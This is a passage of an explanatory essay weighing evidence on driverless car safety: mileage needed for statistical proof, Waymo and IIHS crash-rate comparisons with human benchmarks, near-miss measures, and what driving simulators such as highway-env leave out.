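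Testing for less serious outcomes takes much less driving because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives about 3.9 million failure-free miles, and at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles it gives about 1.6 million. A developer can therefore learn whether its cars crash less often than people do long before it can compare death rates.

Driverless Future, a commentator's blog, objects that the RAND calculation counts deaths when it should count fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people. The blog gives figures of 32,166 fatal crashes and 35,091 deaths. Correcting for this lowers the human benchmark by about 8% and raises the required mileage to about 300 million miles, which strengthens RAND's conclusion.

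A more serious problem is the assumption that every mile is equivalent. Developers change their software, so 275 million miles driven by a series of versions don't prove that the latest one is safe. Miles driven in sunny cities also don't show how a car will perform in snow. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Ladkin, 2025), a post to a system-safety mailing list, quotes an email in which Philip Koopman calls the RAND paper dated and says that much work since then has explored the limits of such calculations. Ladkin also complains that the RAND paper doesn't mention two much older papers from aerospace.

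### Driverless cars against human drivers

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. By June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is close to 275 million, but it doesn't settle the question about deaths, because the company's table puts deaths and serious injuries in one class, and its cars have had some crashes in that class.

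*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed analysis of the first 56.7 million of these miles. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than the human benchmark in three classes: any reported injury, airbag deployment, and suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction came from collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% lower (95% interval: 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types showed a statistically significant increase.

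The company applies the same methods to its later miles. Rates in the table are crashed vehicles per million miles, up to June 2026.

| Severity | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

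The last row is based on very few crashes. Waymo had about three, calculated from the published percentages, while the benchmark predicts 58. Chance could produce a count of three even if the true rate would lead to almost nine, which is still 85% below the benchmark. Missing police reports are a larger worry. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists the case as unknown until it gets one, so a few missing reports would noticeably affect a count this small.

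Independent researchers found a smaller but still large reduction. In *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS summary, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles. They read each incident report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash. Across all companies, 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places and years.

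With 64 crashes, sampling error alone puts the reduction between about 59% and 75%. Deciding which crashes to count adds further uncertainty. But Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly discarded about 136 of its driverless crashes, more than twice as many as they kept.

### Which roads and which human drivers

The choice of human benchmark has a large effect on how much safer Waymo looks than human drivers, because human crash rates differ so much between cities. In Waymo's data, the human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 90% below the local benchmark but would be only 66% below the Phoenix one.

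Waymo therefore takes its benchmarks from the counties where it operates, includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It can't match the time of day because the available mileage data are annual averages, and this matters because crash rates are higher late at night. None of its cities has much snow, so the results don't show how safe its cars are in snow.

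Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, so those comparisons probably understate its safety advantage a little.

The definition of a crash can greatly affect the results. In San Francisco, IIHS found that Waymo had only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, while Waymo's own figure for injuries was 90% fewer. The two figures cover different years, severities and benchmarks, so they don't contradict each other. Streetsblog's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the 35% may just reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. In Austin, IIHS found a rate 4% higher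 than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

Another objection, made in Streetsblog's title, is that the average human driver sets a low standard. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%, with some overlap. Suppose such drivers were involved in half of the 58 serious crashes in Waymo's benchmark but drove few of the miles. Sober, alert drivers would then have had about 29 serious crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's three would be 90% fewer instead of 95%. Waymo agrees that this comparison would be valuable but says nobody knows how many miles impaired people drive.

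Empty cars also make injury rates harder to interpret, because a driverless taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated from federal reports that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Among the more serious driverless crashes, 28% caused an injury, or 44% when the car had a passenger, compared with 66% of similar human crashes. Empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. Some of the fall in injuries therefore comes from having fewer people on board, which benefits the public but isn't evidence about how risky the cars are to ride in.

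All of this evidence is about Waymo. Companies have to report crashes, but not miles driven, to the federal regulator, and IIHS notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. A company with a poor record has little reason to publish its mileage, so we shouldn't assume that Waymo's results hold for driverless cars in general.

### Near misses as a substitute for crashes

Near-miss counts and other measures of how close vehicles come to crashing, known as *surrogate safety measures*, require far less driving than crash counts, but they are useful only if they rise and fall with the number of crashes.

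Tomashevskiy's clearance measure, for example, counts a violation whenever the nearest vehicle is within the safe distance for the car's own speed. If that distance is 5 m plus one second of travel, it is 30 m at 25 m/s. At that speed, a car 28 m behind another going equally fast commits a violation, although the gap isn't closing. The measure counts no violation when the car is 31 m from a stationary truck, although it would need 52 m to stop if it braked at 6 m/s². Tomashevskiy's layer predicts clearance several steps ahead, so it would detect the truck, but a count of current violations would not.

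*Time to collision*, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, handles both cases correctly. It is infinite for the first car and 1.2 seconds for the second. But it is also infinite for a car that follows 5 m behind another at the same speed, even though that car would hit the leader if the leader braked hard.

Even a well-chosen measure can rank two driving systems wrongly. The number of crashes equals the number of near misses times the share that turn into crashes. If one system has half as many near misses but each is twice as likely to become a crash, the two systems crash equally often. Something similar happened on *merge-v0*, where the cars with the fewest collisions also came closest to their neighbours.

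Real crash records allow a rough check of the same idea if minor crashes stand in for near misses. In Waymo's human benchmark, about 5.7% of injury crashes are serious. At that ratio, Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were about three. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, though empty cars and missing police reports may explain part of it. The more frequent crashes therefore made Waymo look less safe than the serious crashes did. A system that rarely has minor crashes but occasionally fails at high speed would instead look safer by this measure than it is.

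Tow-away crashes are even less reliable as a sign of severity. The federal data that Jang studied include 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Operators send a tow truck for any car that can't resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. Automated cars appeared to have ten times the human share of serious crashes while reversing when Jang counted every tow as a sign of a serious crash, but no such crashes remained when he counted only tows of the other vehicle.

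A proper test of a simulator would run several driving systems with known road records through it and check whether the simulated results ranked them in the same order. This would be hard to do now for highway-env or MetaDrive, because only one driverless operator publishes the mileage needed for a road record. Human drivers could provide a second data point, but two are too few to show that a simulator can distinguish a good system from a slightly better one.

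### What the simulated traffic leaves out

Waymo's record suggests that simulated and real crashes are most likely to differ in collisions where the front of one vehicle hits the rear of another. These make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17% in the human benchmark. Their rate was only 48% lower than the benchmark, while the rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower. As the automated driver makes fewer mistakes, a growing share of its remaining crashes results from what other road users do.

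Teoh and colleagues found the same pattern. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. The rule-following cars in highway-env keep their distance, so the agent's car should rarely be rear-ended there. Such a simulator leaves out much of the danger that remains for a good automated driver, and an agent trained in it has no incentive to learn to brake gently when another car is close behind.

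Perception is another difference between simulation and real driving, since a real car must estimate the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles from its sensors. At 25 m/s, a car travels 12.5 m during a half-second delay in noticing a hazard, so on a real road the collision rate of an agent that uses narrow gaps could rise more than that of a clumsier agent that stays further back.

A simulated collision rate also leaves out severity. In Waymo's reports, 41% of collisions changed the speed of either vehicle by less than 1 mph, which usually means no more than a dent or a scratch. Simulators could easily record impact speed, which would allow researchers to compare crashes of similar severity.

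Neither the highway-env collision rates nor Waymo's published rates account for fault. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars were the striking vehicle 0.12 times for every time they were struck. For human drivers the ratio is 1. This comparison could exaggerate the difference if automated cars brake abruptly and make others more likely to hit them, although Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact.

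Jang identified the striking vehicle from the recorded points of contact. A language model was given the operators' own descriptions of the crashes and told to judge by contact geometry alone. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage pointed to the automated car as the striking vehicle, but the model agreed in only seven. The operators' wording apparently influenced its judgement of who had hit whom.
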